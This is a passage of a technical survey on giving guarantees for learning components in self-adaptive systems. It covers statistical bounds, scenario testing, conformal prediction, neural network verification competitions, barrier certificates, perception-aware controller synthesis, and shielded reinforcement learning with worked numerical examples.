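The confidence calculation also has two gaps. It uses a single factor of 0.9 for all the training labels, but at 90% confidence per label, up to about 12,300 of the 122,880 may be off by more than one point. It also uses d = 86, which is the VC dimension of the linear functions, but the result requires the VC dimension of their squared errors, which can be larger. Fixing either gap would require a further argument or a wider bound.

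### Are there tighter bounds?

One possible shortcut relies on the finite precision of computer numbers, which limits a regressor with 86 parameters of 32 bits to 2^2752 forms. Applying Hoeffding's bound to each form and adding up the error probabilities gives a Δ of 882, slightly worse than Vapnik's 794. *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure* (2024) notes that such shortcuts often bring no visible gain at practical sample sizes. It offers a family of bounds with an adjustable dimension and picks the best one for the available amount of data. The improvement is non-trivial when the sample is not massive, but nobody appears to have applied these bounds to a self-adaptive system.

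A simpler remedy is to stop training and test the finished regressor on new data. The bound then has to cover one function instead of all of them, so it no longer depends on d. With 122,880 test examples, Hoeffding's bound gives a Δ of 39, or an error about six points above the measured one. The examples would still have to be independent, and the result would no longer apply after the next training step.

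*Lifelong Self-Adaptation*, researchportal.be's summary of a doctoral project that ended in June 2023, treats drift and the effect of learning on a system's guarantees as separate research problems. The analysis it describes again combines computational learning theory with statistical model checking.

### Testing the whole system as a black box

The theorem bounds the regressor's average error, and the system's possible loss follows from that bound. An engineer could instead measure the loss directly. In *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, Mandrioli and Maggio (2021) propose running the complete adaptive system many times under random conditions, recording one performance figure per run and keeping the worst. They take the mathematics from scenario theory, a tool of robust control.

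The calculation is the one that limited the failure rate of the Augsburg planner after 100 successes. If a share s of all possible runs would be worse than some level, the probability that n independent tests all miss that share is

(1 − s)^n = β.

If β is tiny and s is 2%, the engineer can be confident that at most 2% of future runs will be worse than the worst test. The engineer can use the formula without knowing how the system works or how its performance is distributed.

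One test system sends patients' health data to external services and favours providers that have answered reliably. In 500 simulated tests with random workloads and failures, the highest average in any test was 2.081 attempts per request. With s = 0.02, β is 0.00004, so the average stays within this bound in 98% of runs, with 99.996% confidence. The highest average was the same after 250 tests, but the confidence was only 99.36%.

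Mandrioli and Maggio compared this with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the worst results and extrapolates. The estimated probability of needing more than 1.9 attempts was 0.92% when they fitted the curve to the 100 worst tests and 0.37% when they used the 25 worst. They could not use the theory to decide between the two estimates.

The approach also works for learning components. Their second system compresses video and adjusts its settings after every frame. They tested four strategies, including a simple reinforcement learner that tries random settings 20% of the time, on 160 sports videos. The table gives the worst video for each strategy, measured by how far, on average, its frames fell short of the image similarity target (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) or exceeded the target size.

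| Strategy | Worst similarity shortfall | Worst size excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random settings | 0.325 | 82,488 bytes |
| Model predictive control | 0.457 | 8,718 bytes |
| Integral control | 0.169 | 992,342 bytes |
| Reinforcement learner | 0.178 | 35,191 bytes |

With 160 tests, each number is a bound for 97% of such videos, with 99.2% confidence. If the bound has to cover 99% of videos, the confidence drops to only 80%. The learner came out as the best compromise, and nobody had to analyse what it had learned.

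The same method applies to adaptation space reduction. For comparison, Gheibi and colleagues verified all 4,096 options in each of the 170 cycles where options were cut, and the worst loss was 10.4 points. If those cycles were independent samples of future conditions, at most 1.8% of future cycles would lose more than that, with 95% confidence. The 10.4-point limit is a third of the theorem's bound and has higher confidence, but it covers only about 98% of cycles. Consecutive cycles of one network are also not independent, so a proper test would use separate simulations with different weather and traffic.

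Tests on the physical network would also include the consequences of errors in the runtime model, which the theorem leaves out.

Test conditions have to match the conditions of use. Without the 1080p videos, the reinforcement learner's worst size excess would have been 25,153 bytes instead of 35,191, even though the remaining videos included both higher and lower resolutions. Mandrioli and Maggio also warn that, for a traffic-control system, the bounds no longer hold if the test length changes. This matters particularly for a component that keeps learning, because a bound from one-day tests covers only its first day.

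### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction instead of bounding the whole system. Take a trained regressor and n calibration examples that it has not trained on, and sort its absolute errors by size. For a coverage of 1 − α, let q be the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Then, for a new example,

Pr(|y − ŷ| ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest. The proof needs only a symmetry argument. If the new example is exchangeable with the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. This argument doesn't depend on the regressor's VC dimension, so the regressor can be a deep network.

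For adaptation space reduction, whole cycles are a better unit for margins than single options, because the planner looks at thousands of options in each cycle. In each calibration cycle, the checker verifies every option and finds the best. The software then records how far the prediction for that option lay above the lowest prediction. If the 90th smallest of 99 such distances is three points, the software keeps every option predicted within three points of the lowest prediction in later cycles. The reduced space will contain the best option with at least 90% probability, as long as the new cycle is exchangeable with the calibration cycles. At 0.2 seconds per option, calibration takes about 22 hours of computing, which an engineer can do in advance on a simulator.

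The drawback is that the number of options left is no longer fixed. A poor regressor produces large distances, so the rule keeps more options and verification may miss its deadline. If the software then cuts the list short to save time, the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

The coverage is also an average over cycles. If a tenth of cycles are stormy, a rule that always keeps the best option in calm weather and always drops it in storms has a coverage of exactly 90%. The coverage is averaged over calibration sets as well. With 99 cycles in each set, the coverage from a particular set varies around 90% with a standard deviation of three percentage points, so an unlucky engineer may get 85%.

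Drift breaks the symmetry the proof relies on. If a new source of interference affects 20% of cycles and the rest are unchanged, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, because nothing is known about the regressor's errors in the new conditions. If it affects every cycle, no coverage is guaranteed. In *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems*, Gheibi and Weyns (2022) regard such shifts as a particularly important challenge for systems that learn.

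The managing system will not detect the fall by itself, since it has results only for the options it kept, and those still pass their checks. To measure coverage, the full space has to be verified again from time to time, which a separate computer can do afterwards using a recorded cycle. With one such audit every hour, a drop in coverage to 72% would mean that the best option was missing in about seven of the 24 cycles audited each day, where two or three would be normal.

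## Can the learned component itself be verified?

Result checkers and statistical bounds treat the learner as a black box. But a neural network that has stopped training is a fixed mathematical function, and a tool can try to prove properties of it directly. Usually, the property is that the output stays in an allowed set for every input in some region. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) formulates this as a search for an input x in a region X for which the network's output f(x) lies in a set Y of unwanted outputs. If such an x exists, the verifier returns it as a counterexample. If not, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in X, which testing could never establish.

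### How a proof works

Most of the networks that researchers verify use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z). When z is positive the unit is active and passes z on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. A very small network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the output

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Suppose the specification requires an output of at most 3. Interval arithmetic is the check that needs the least computation. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2 and the sum is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, while the first unit reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and the second only when x2 = −1.

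The verifier can do better by considering separately which units are active.

| Active units | Output | Largest possible value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 2·x1 | 2 |
| First only | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Second only | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 2, so the property holds. The verifier could also cut the range of x2 in half. When x2 is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs at most 2 and the second at most 1. The other half is symmetrical, so interval arithmetic now proves a limit of 3. With pieces of width w, it proves a limit of 2 + w. Proving a limit of 2.1 therefore takes 20 pieces, and no number of pieces is enough to prove the exact limit of 2.

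A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of active units. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Practical verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute bounds that are quick to obtain. If these are inconclusive, they pick one unit and consider its active and inactive cases separately. They stop exploring a branch as soon as its bounds prove the property there.

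### From Reluplex to current verifiers

Reluplex was a landmark because it could handle networks with 300 ReLUs, while earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In the prototype, 45 networks of this size could replace the system's table of advice, reducing storage from more than 2 GB to less than 3 MB. Engineers had tested an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out bad advice on untested inputs.

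Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder straight ahead. It also proved for 41 networks, in about 110 hours of computing, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit when the intruder is distant and much slower, but it ran out of time on the other four. It found an input for which one network contradicted the original table.

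Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the 13 competing tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within 116 seconds each, including the ones Reluplex had failed to solve. A case counts as solved if the tool either proves it or refutes it with a counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%.

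| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Database and video-streaming components | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 111 s | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 480 s | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% |
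| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 min | 100% |

The difficulty of verification depends on the property and the network's operations as well as its size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its properties are easier to verify because they let only one pixel change. The transformers are harder because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. For the traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples in all 36 solved cases and proved no properties.

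The second row is the closest to self-adaptive software because one of its components selects the bitrate of a video stream. The properties include keeping the prediction error within a limit and giving a larger output for a larger input.

Most of the image properties concern local robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a particular test image. Proving this doesn't show that the label is right, or that the network will recognise a different pedestrian. Even this limited property often fails. One of the classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe was trained for provable robustness and labels 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range, a verifier certified only 66.0%. Another 6.6% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

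Eight of the 13 tools also returned at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although the coding agent Claude Code wrote it in two months. But the competition can miss false proofs, because it counts a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the score can't show whether ACT's extra 77 proofs are sound, though ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

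In the long term, the organisers want to require a proof that other software can check. This would apply a result checker to the verifier itself, so a certifier would no longer have to trust the whole tool.

### Analysing the network and the managed system together

A correct proof about a network can still say little about the system that uses it. In an example with invented numbers, a service has a queue of q thousand requests, and a network sets its capacity for the next minute to c = 2 + q/2 thousand. A verifier proves that c lies between 3 and 5 whenever q lies between 2 and 6. If a thousand requests arrive each minute, the next queue is

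q_new = q + a − c = q/2 + a − 2.

When a lies between 3 and 5, a queue that starts between 2 and 6 stays in that range forever. When a rises to 8, a queue of 6 grows to 9 and then to 10.5, which breaks a limit of 10. The network and its proof are the same in both cases, so the proof alone doesn't guarantee that the queue stays within the limit. Katz and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their work. They prove which advice their networks give, but not that an aircraft following it avoids a collision.

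Reachability analysis closes the gap by computing, step by step, every state the combined system can enter. The analysis has to preserve the relation between the queue and the capacity. A tool that keeps only a separate interval for each could combine the longest queue with the lowest capacity, although the network never sets a low capacity for a long queue. Starting from a queue between 4 and 6, with 3 to 5 thousand arrivals, the tool would obtain upper bounds of 7, 9 and 12 for the next three minutes. The true upper bound stays at 6, but the tool would fail to prove that the queue stays within a limit of 10.

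Two tools from the competition, CORA and NNV, can analyse such closed loops. They represent sets of states as shapes called zonotopes and star sets, which preserve linear relations between variables. A typical task for CORA is to show that a car controlled by a network keeps a safe distance for a fixed period. The result does not cover later times unless the tool also finds a set that the system never leaves, such as the range from 2 to 6 above.

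### Barrier certificates

When random events can push the system out of any such set, a barrier certificate can limit the probability that it becomes unsafe. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, define it as a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 in every state x.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 in every state outside the safe set.
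3. From every safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is at most B(x).

If all three conditions hold, a system that starts in state x0 stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x0). This is because B is never negative and is at least 1 when the system becomes unsafe. If the probability of becoming unsafe exceeded B(x0), B would have to rise on average, which the conditions rule out.

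For example, suppose a backlog of jobs falls by one each minute with probability 0.6 and rises by one with probability 0.4. The backlog must not reach ten, and the service stops when it reaches zero. The function B(x) = 1.5^(x − 10) meets the conditions, because 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 / 1.5 = 1. If the backlog starts at three, B is 1.5^−7, so the probability of reaching ten is at most 5.9%.

Now suppose the service keeps running when the backlog is zero, and the backlog then stays at zero with probability 0.6 and rises to one with probability 0.4. The third condition fails only in that state, where B rises by 20% on average. The guarantee no longer holds, and the backlog is certain to reach ten eventually. Testing the condition on sampled states could easily miss that state.

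For complicated systems, engineers train a neural network to act as B and then have to check it in every state. One method combines the certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics into a single network, which an ordinary verifier can analyse. Ladner and colleagues include 12 such cases, with two to six state variables and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each certificate has to show that the system respects its constraints and never leaves the certified set. Three tools proved six of the certificates valid and found counterexamples to the other six.

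A related benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor, with a small neural network replacing the equations of motion. Two tools solved all 80 cases, while the next best solved nine. The proofs apply to the quadrotor only to the extent that the network describes its flight correctly.

The third condition is especially hard to establish when the disturbances are unknown, because nobody can calculate the expected value exactly. Cao and colleagues therefore monitor the condition during operation instead of proving it beforehand.

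### Building a controller around measured errors

Both methods need a model of how the network's input depends on the state of the world. If the input comes from a camera, the model has to produce images. One benchmark in the competition does this for a taxiing aircraft by joining the controller to a second network that generates runway images from the aircraft's position and heading. The proof then applies to the real aircraft only if the generated images resemble real ones.

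Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, avoid modelling images. Their method, DeepDECS, measures how often a perception network is wrong and designs a controller that allows for the errors. It has three stages:

1. The software runs the trained network on a representative test set and counts how often it confuses each class with another. It counts separately for inputs that pass a quick check, such as a confidence of at least 0.8.
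2. It adds these error rates to a Markov model of the system that initially assumes perfect perception.
3. It searches for controllers that meet the requirements in the extended model, using probabilistic model checking to evaluate them.

In their main example, a robot has to predict at each waypoint whether it is on a collision course with another moving agent. The test set has 49,000 inputs. The table gives the share of each kind of prediction, following the formula in the paper. (The paper's worked example divides by the totals for each confidence level instead.)

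| True situation | Confident alarm | Confident all-clear | Unsure alarm | Unsure all-clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On collision course | 41.0% | 3.2% | 49.6% | 6.3% |
| Not on collision course | 2.9% | 57.9% | 19.5% | 19.8% |

The network misses 9.5% of dangerous situations. The controller chooses how to respond to each prediction. In the paper's model, another agent is nearby 80% of the time and on a collision course in a quarter of those cases. Each wait takes five time units, after which the robot looks again. These numbers give the following results for a single waypoint.

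| When the robot waits | Probability of no collision | Average waiting time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 80.0% | 0 |
| After confident alarms | 86.9% | 0.6 |
| After every alarm | 97.2% | 2.3 |
| After everything except a confident all-clear | 98.8% | 4.0 |

If the requirement is 90% per waypoint, the last two controllers meet it, and the designer can choose between speed and safety. Without the confidence check, the controller could not distinguish the two kinds of all-clear, and the last option would not exist. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding such checks never makes the best available controller worse, and that if no controller meets the requirements with perfect perception, none will with a neural network.

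The guarantee depends on the test set. With 5,621 dangerous examples, the 9.5% miss rate has a sampling error of less than one percentage point, but fog or a new camera could change the rate by much more. If the miss rate rose to 40% and nothing else changed, a robot that waits after every alarm would have only an 89.3% chance of avoiding a collision. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reduces this problem by measuring the errors separately for each environment condition.

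The model also draws a new, independent error for each observation, whereas a real network that fails to detect an approaching agent once may fail again five seconds later. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the same kind of error table and also needs no access to the network's weights. This makes the approach practical for large networks, but the result describes average errors rather than every input.

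### Verifying a network again after an update

Calinescu and colleagues explicitly assume that the network does not learn at runtime. If it does, engineers can repeat the whole verification after each update or try to reuse part of the previous one.

The method that takes the least computation is to prove the property for a range of weights in advance, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do. In the two-unit example, suppose training can change the weights on the two ReLU outputs in the sum. The largest output is twice the larger weight, so the limit of 3 holds for all weights between 0 and 1.5, and an update from 1 to 1.3 needs no new proof. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) applies this idea to whole networks by replacing each weight with an interval. Wider intervals allow more learning but give looser bounds. If only the last layer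 changes, the verifier can instead reuse its results for the earlier layers.

When the weights leave the proved range, the verifier can still reuse its earlier division of the problem into cases. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the old proof's final set of cases and favours the splits that helped most. The verifier must recompute the bounds for each case, which limits the saving. A proof with 100 final cases also contains 99 intermediate ones, so starting from the final cases avoids just under half of the checks. The saving is larger if better splits shorten the new proof, and smaller if the update makes some old cases inconclusive.

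Elsaleh and colleagues instead reuse conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive units that cannot occur together with an unwanted output. Their verifier records these conflicts so that later queries can skip them. On three verification tasks, this made the verifier up to 1.9 times as fast. However, they prove the method sound only if the network is unchanged and the new query's input region and set of unwanted outputs lie within those of the earlier query. In the two-unit example, "both units active" is a conflict for outputs above 3. If both output weights rise to 1.6, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 activates both units and gives 3.2, so a verifier that kept the conflict could accept a false proof. Even if the network is unchanged, drift can invalidate old conflicts by moving inputs outside the region that the earlier query covered.

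Whether verification can keep up with learning depends on the network and how often it updates. α,β-CROWN checked many ACAS Xu properties in about two seconds each. At that speed, it could check 240 properties of a similar network in DeltaIoT's eight-minute analysis window, so it could verify a small learner after every update if the learner updates once per cycle, but not if it updates several times a second. The CIFAR-100 networks take too long to verify even for DeltaIoT, because the 40 cases that α,β-CROWN failed to solve would alone take 67 minutes and remain unresolved.

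An engineer can avoid the deadline by training a copy of the network while the verified version stays in use, and replacing the old version only when the copy passes verification. The system then never runs unverified weights, but it adapts more slowly, and a copy that fails brings no improvement. For perception networks, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS in a similar way, by measuring the updated network's errors and synthesising a new controller from them. This avoids a proof about the weights, but it needs new labelled examples, and a robot may have few of those soon after its surroundings change.

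## How can a system learn by trial and error without unsafe actions?

Engineers can verify a trained network before using it, but a reinforcement learner often has to act on the managed system to learn. Result checkers test a whole plan before it runs, while a learner that picks one action at a time needs a check on each action from the start of training.

### Exploration in an adaptive system

When a self-adaptive system uses reinforcement learning, the learner, or agent, is the managing system, and an action usually means switching to another adaptation option. Q-learning, the method most common in this field, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total future reward. After an action leads to reward r and state s′, the agent updates the estimate by the rule

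Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α sets how strongly new experience overrides the old estimate, and the discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards.

The agent can only improve estimates for actions it takes. Under the usual rule, ε-greedy, it picks a random action with probability ε (exploration) and otherwise the one with the highest estimate (exploitation). *Feature Model-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Self-Adaptive Services* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2020) tested this rule on CloudRM, a service that assigns computing tasks to virtual machines and virtual machines to physical ones. CloudRM has 344 adaptation options, and its reward falls with energy use and with the number of virtual machines it starts or moves. Every choice was random at first, and ε then shrank by 3% after each step, which gives about 33 random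 choices in total. Each configuration ran for an hour, so the service spent about 33 hours in randomly chosen configurations.

### Why a valid configuration can be unsafe

Metzger and colleagues reduce this waste with a feature model, a tree of the system's features with rules about which can go together. In their web shop example, the recommendation feature requires at least a medium level of data logging. The agent only tries combinations that obey the rules. It also uses the tree to decide the order in which to try them, for instance by starting with the features that occur in the most valid combinations.

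With this order, CloudRM first reached 90% of its final reward after 29 hours instead of 74. Across both orders tested, it also started or moved 7.8% fewer virtual machines, while energy use barely changed. A later version of the study covered two systems and reported that learning was 33.7% faster on average (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2022, *Realizing self-adaptive systems via online reinforcement learning and feature-model-guided exploration*).

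These are gains in speed, and the feature model guarantees only that the features are compatible. The web shop, for example, has to answer requests within 500 milliseconds. Running search, recommendations and full logging together could break that limit with more than 1,000 simultaneous users, but the feature model always permits the combination because it doesn't include the number of users or response times.

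Switching between configurations can also be unsafe. In DeltaIoT, for example, packets circle when only half of the motes have changed their routing. Metzger and colleagues assume that the system can move directly from any configuration to any other, but note that in practice only certain paths may be allowed.

### Penalties and limits on average cost

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens does not guarantee that an agent will avoid unsafe actions. Suppose a routing in DeltaIoT saves energy worth 2 points per cycle but has a 1% chance of leaving a door sensor without a route. If the penalty for losing the route is 100 points, the expected penalty is 1 point, so a perfectly trained agent will choose the routing every time.

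A penalty of 1,000 points reverses the agent's decision only once the agent knows the risk. It learns the risk by causing the failure, which takes 100 tries on average. There is a 61% chance that the first 50 tries all go well, in which case the agent estimates that the routing is the best option available.

Constrained learning separates cost from reward. The agent maximises its reward subject to a limit on the cost, where each unsafe step costs 1 and every other step 0. Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, write the limit on the long-run average as

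lim (H → ∞) (1/H) · E[C_0 + C_1 + … + C_(H−1)] ≤ δ,

where C_t is the cost of step t. With δ = 0.02, an agent may be unsafe in 20 of every 1,000 steps. Even δ = 0 is weaker than it looks, because any fixed number of accidents, divided by an ever longer run, averages out to zero.

Many algorithms enforce such a limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. The weight responds to violations that have already happened. Fiorino concludes in a doctoral dissertation that without a model, such methods inevitably break their constraints during training, which largely confines them to simulators.

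### Shields and the safety game

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, and it is computed from a model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a delivery drone that must not fly into a building. The designer specifies which states are unsafe and models how actions change the state. A deterministic version of the model leaves out the probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent. In the resulting safety game, the agent picks an action, the opponent picks any outcome the model allows, and the agent loses if the drone ever reaches an unsafe state.

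A state is dangerous if the opponent can force a loss from it whatever the agent does. An algorithm finds these states by working backwards:

1. Start with the set of unsafe states.
2. Add every state in which each available action has some outcome inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no state is added.

The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, at least one action keeps the agent in the region whatever the outcome, so an agent that takes only such actions never loses. Computing this region takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

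The following grid is a reduced version of the drone example. The drone flies one cell north or east at a time, and on either move a gust from the southwest can push it diagonally northeast instead. A building fills column 5 in rows A to C. Row D, to the north, is open air, and the drone is safe once it gets there. Each number is the round in which the algorithm marks that cell as dangerous.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
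| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| B | safe | safe | safe | dangerous (1) | building |
| A | safe | safe | dangerous (2) | dangerous (1) | building |

A drone in cell 4A or 4B hits the building if it flies east, or if it flies north and a gust comes. Cell 4C is safe because a drone that flies north from there reaches row D with or without a gust.

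In the second round the algorithm adds 3A. Flying east from there leads to 4A or 4B. Flying north leads to 3B in calm air, but a gust carries the drone to 4B, where a second gust can cause a safety violation. Cell 3B is safe, since flying north leads to 3C or 4C. The third round adds nothing, so the algorithm stops.

The shield now permits every move that stays in the winning region under both outcomes. It blocks three of the 18 moves in the nine safe cells: flying east from 2A, 3B and 4C. Flying east from 2A is two moves away from any possible collision, so a check on the next step alone would miss the danger. A drone that starts in a safe cell never hits the building, however badly it has learned and however often the gusts come. This guarantee holds only for gusts like those in the model, and would fail if a gust moved the drone two cells.

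### Before or after the agent's choice

Könighofer and colleagues distinguish two ways of connecting a shield to an agent. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe. Post-shielding works with almost any learning algorithm because the agent needs no changes.

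Post-shielding can interfere with learning, though. Suppose the agent picks east in 2A, the shield substitutes north, and the drone gets through. If the software credits the reward to east, the agent learns to prefer a move it never made. The software should credit north, the action the drone carried out. Overwriting actions can also slow exploration. If the algorithm ranks its options, the shield can limit this slowdown by substituting the agent's second choice.

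In a test by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone, modelled as trying to collide with it, flew in the same area. The shielded agent never collided, and it learned the task in a fraction of the steps the unshielded agent needed because it didn't have to learn collision avoidance, the hard part. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, after many collisions in training. Shielding can also hinder learning, because an agent that never encounters unsafe states may generalise less well, and a strict shield may keep the agent from finding the best policy.

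### Shields that accept a small risk

A shield that treats every possible gust as certain can leave the agent with no permitted action. It would also treat a sensor that fails once in a million readings as one that always fails at the worst moment. Probabilistic shields therefore use an MDP and a risk threshold ε (unrelated to the ε of exploration). For each state, the shield computes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps. It runs h rounds of value iteration, starting with V = 1 for unsafe states and 0 for the rest, and takes the minimum over the actions instead of the maximum. The shield permits an action if the lowest achievable risk after that action is at most ε, which in effect assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards.

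If each move in the grid has a 5% chance of meeting a gust, the lowest risk is 5% from 4B, 9.75% from 4A and 0.25% from 3A. The table gives the risk of six moves that the absolute shield would never permit.

| Move | Lowest risk of a collision | Limit of 3% | Limit of 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East from 2A | 0.24% | permitted | permitted |
| North from 3A | 0.25% | permitted | permitted |
| East from 3B | 4.75% | blocked | permitted |
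| North from 4B | 5% | blocked | permitted |
| East from 3A | 9.5% | blocked | blocked |
| North from 4A | 9.75% | blocked | blocked |

No move in 4A is within either limit. For states like this, the designer has to define a fallback, such as landing or taking the least risky move.

Könighofer and colleagues ran a larger version, also with a 5% chance of displacement, a horizon of 20 steps and limits of 0, 3 and 5%. Lower limits led to fewer collisions. The shield with a limit of zero made the drone take a longer route around the buildings. The other two shields let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from them than the unshielded agent flew. The agent learned faster and collected more reward with these two shields than with the strictest shield or no shield.

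The horizon has to be finite because small risks add up over many steps. With an infinite horizon, even an unavoidable risk of 0.1% per step would add up to certainty, so the shield would block every action. Designers can set the horizon to the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery.

A finite horizon does not determine how the shield should treat repeated risks. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four decisions in which action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification limits the total risk over the four steps to 0.1, so a policy that uses B once meets the limit, but this does not determine whether the shield should permit B at the second step.

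The shield could allow B because the agent can still choose A from then on, so the remaining risk is exactly 0.1. But the same reasoning applies at each step, so the shield would let an agent take B all four times, which has a total risk of 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. The shield could instead allow B only if the agent has not used it before. This keeps the total risk within the limit, but such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they count past risks even when nothing went wrong. The shield could also forbid B altogether, which works here but in other models can block every action even though safe policies exist.

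Könighofer and colleagues choose the first answer and acknowledge that the shielded policy may then break the specification. This is important for certifiers because a shield with a 3% limit guarantees only that a continuation with at most 3% risk exists at each decision, not that the whole mission has at most 3% risk.

### What if the model is uncertain?

All of these shields rely on a model, and the gusts may be stronger than the designer assumed. A cautious model protects against this but reduces performance. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start with a cautious model and relax it as measurements come in.

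One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. At speed v, with braking rate B, it needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. On a downhill track of unknown slope, gravity reduces the braking rate by some amount f, and the designer knows only that f is at most F. The shield lets the train accelerate only if it could still stop in time after the next control cycle.

In an invented example, v is 20 m/s, B is 1 m/s² and F is 0.5 m/s². Without measurements, the shield has to assume a stopping distance of 400 metres. If the slope is constant and the sensor's noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 0.2 m/s², the average of n readings plus σ·z/√n is an upper bound on f, and for z = 5.2 the bound has a one in ten million chance of being wrong. If the readings average 0.02 m/s², 25 of them reduce the assumed stopping distance to 259 metres, and 100 reduce it to 228 metres.

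Each new bound may be wrong, so the shield keeps a safety budget, which starts at the total permitted probability of failure and shrinks by the error probability of each new bound. When the budget runs out, the shield computes no more bounds and continues to protect the train with the existing ones. A learned policy decides when to compute a new bound and which readings to average, without access to their values, and no reading counts in more than one control cycle. Otherwise the agent could keep only the favourable readings, which would bias the bounds.

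The resulting theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system never enters an unsafe state during the entire run, where ε is the starting budget. Most of the experiments use a budget of 10^−7 per episode, so the total risk over 10,000 training episodes is at most 0.1%. A proof assistant, KeYmaera X, checks that the control rule is safe for all values within the bounds. Of the 32 statements to prove across the case studies, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

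The table compares average crashes and rewards. Neither the adaptive shield nor a fixed, cautious one allowed a single crash.

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with adaptive shield | Reward with fixed shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train, irregular tracks, precise sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
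| Train, smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Adapting recovered most of the reward lost to caution, and shielding added at most 15% to the training time. But the theorem assumes that the equations cover every movement the real system can make, that the slope changes no faster than a known rate, and that the noise has the stated distribution. All five environments were simulations that met these assumptions, so the absence of crashes confirms that the software works as proved, but is not evidence that a real railway meets them.

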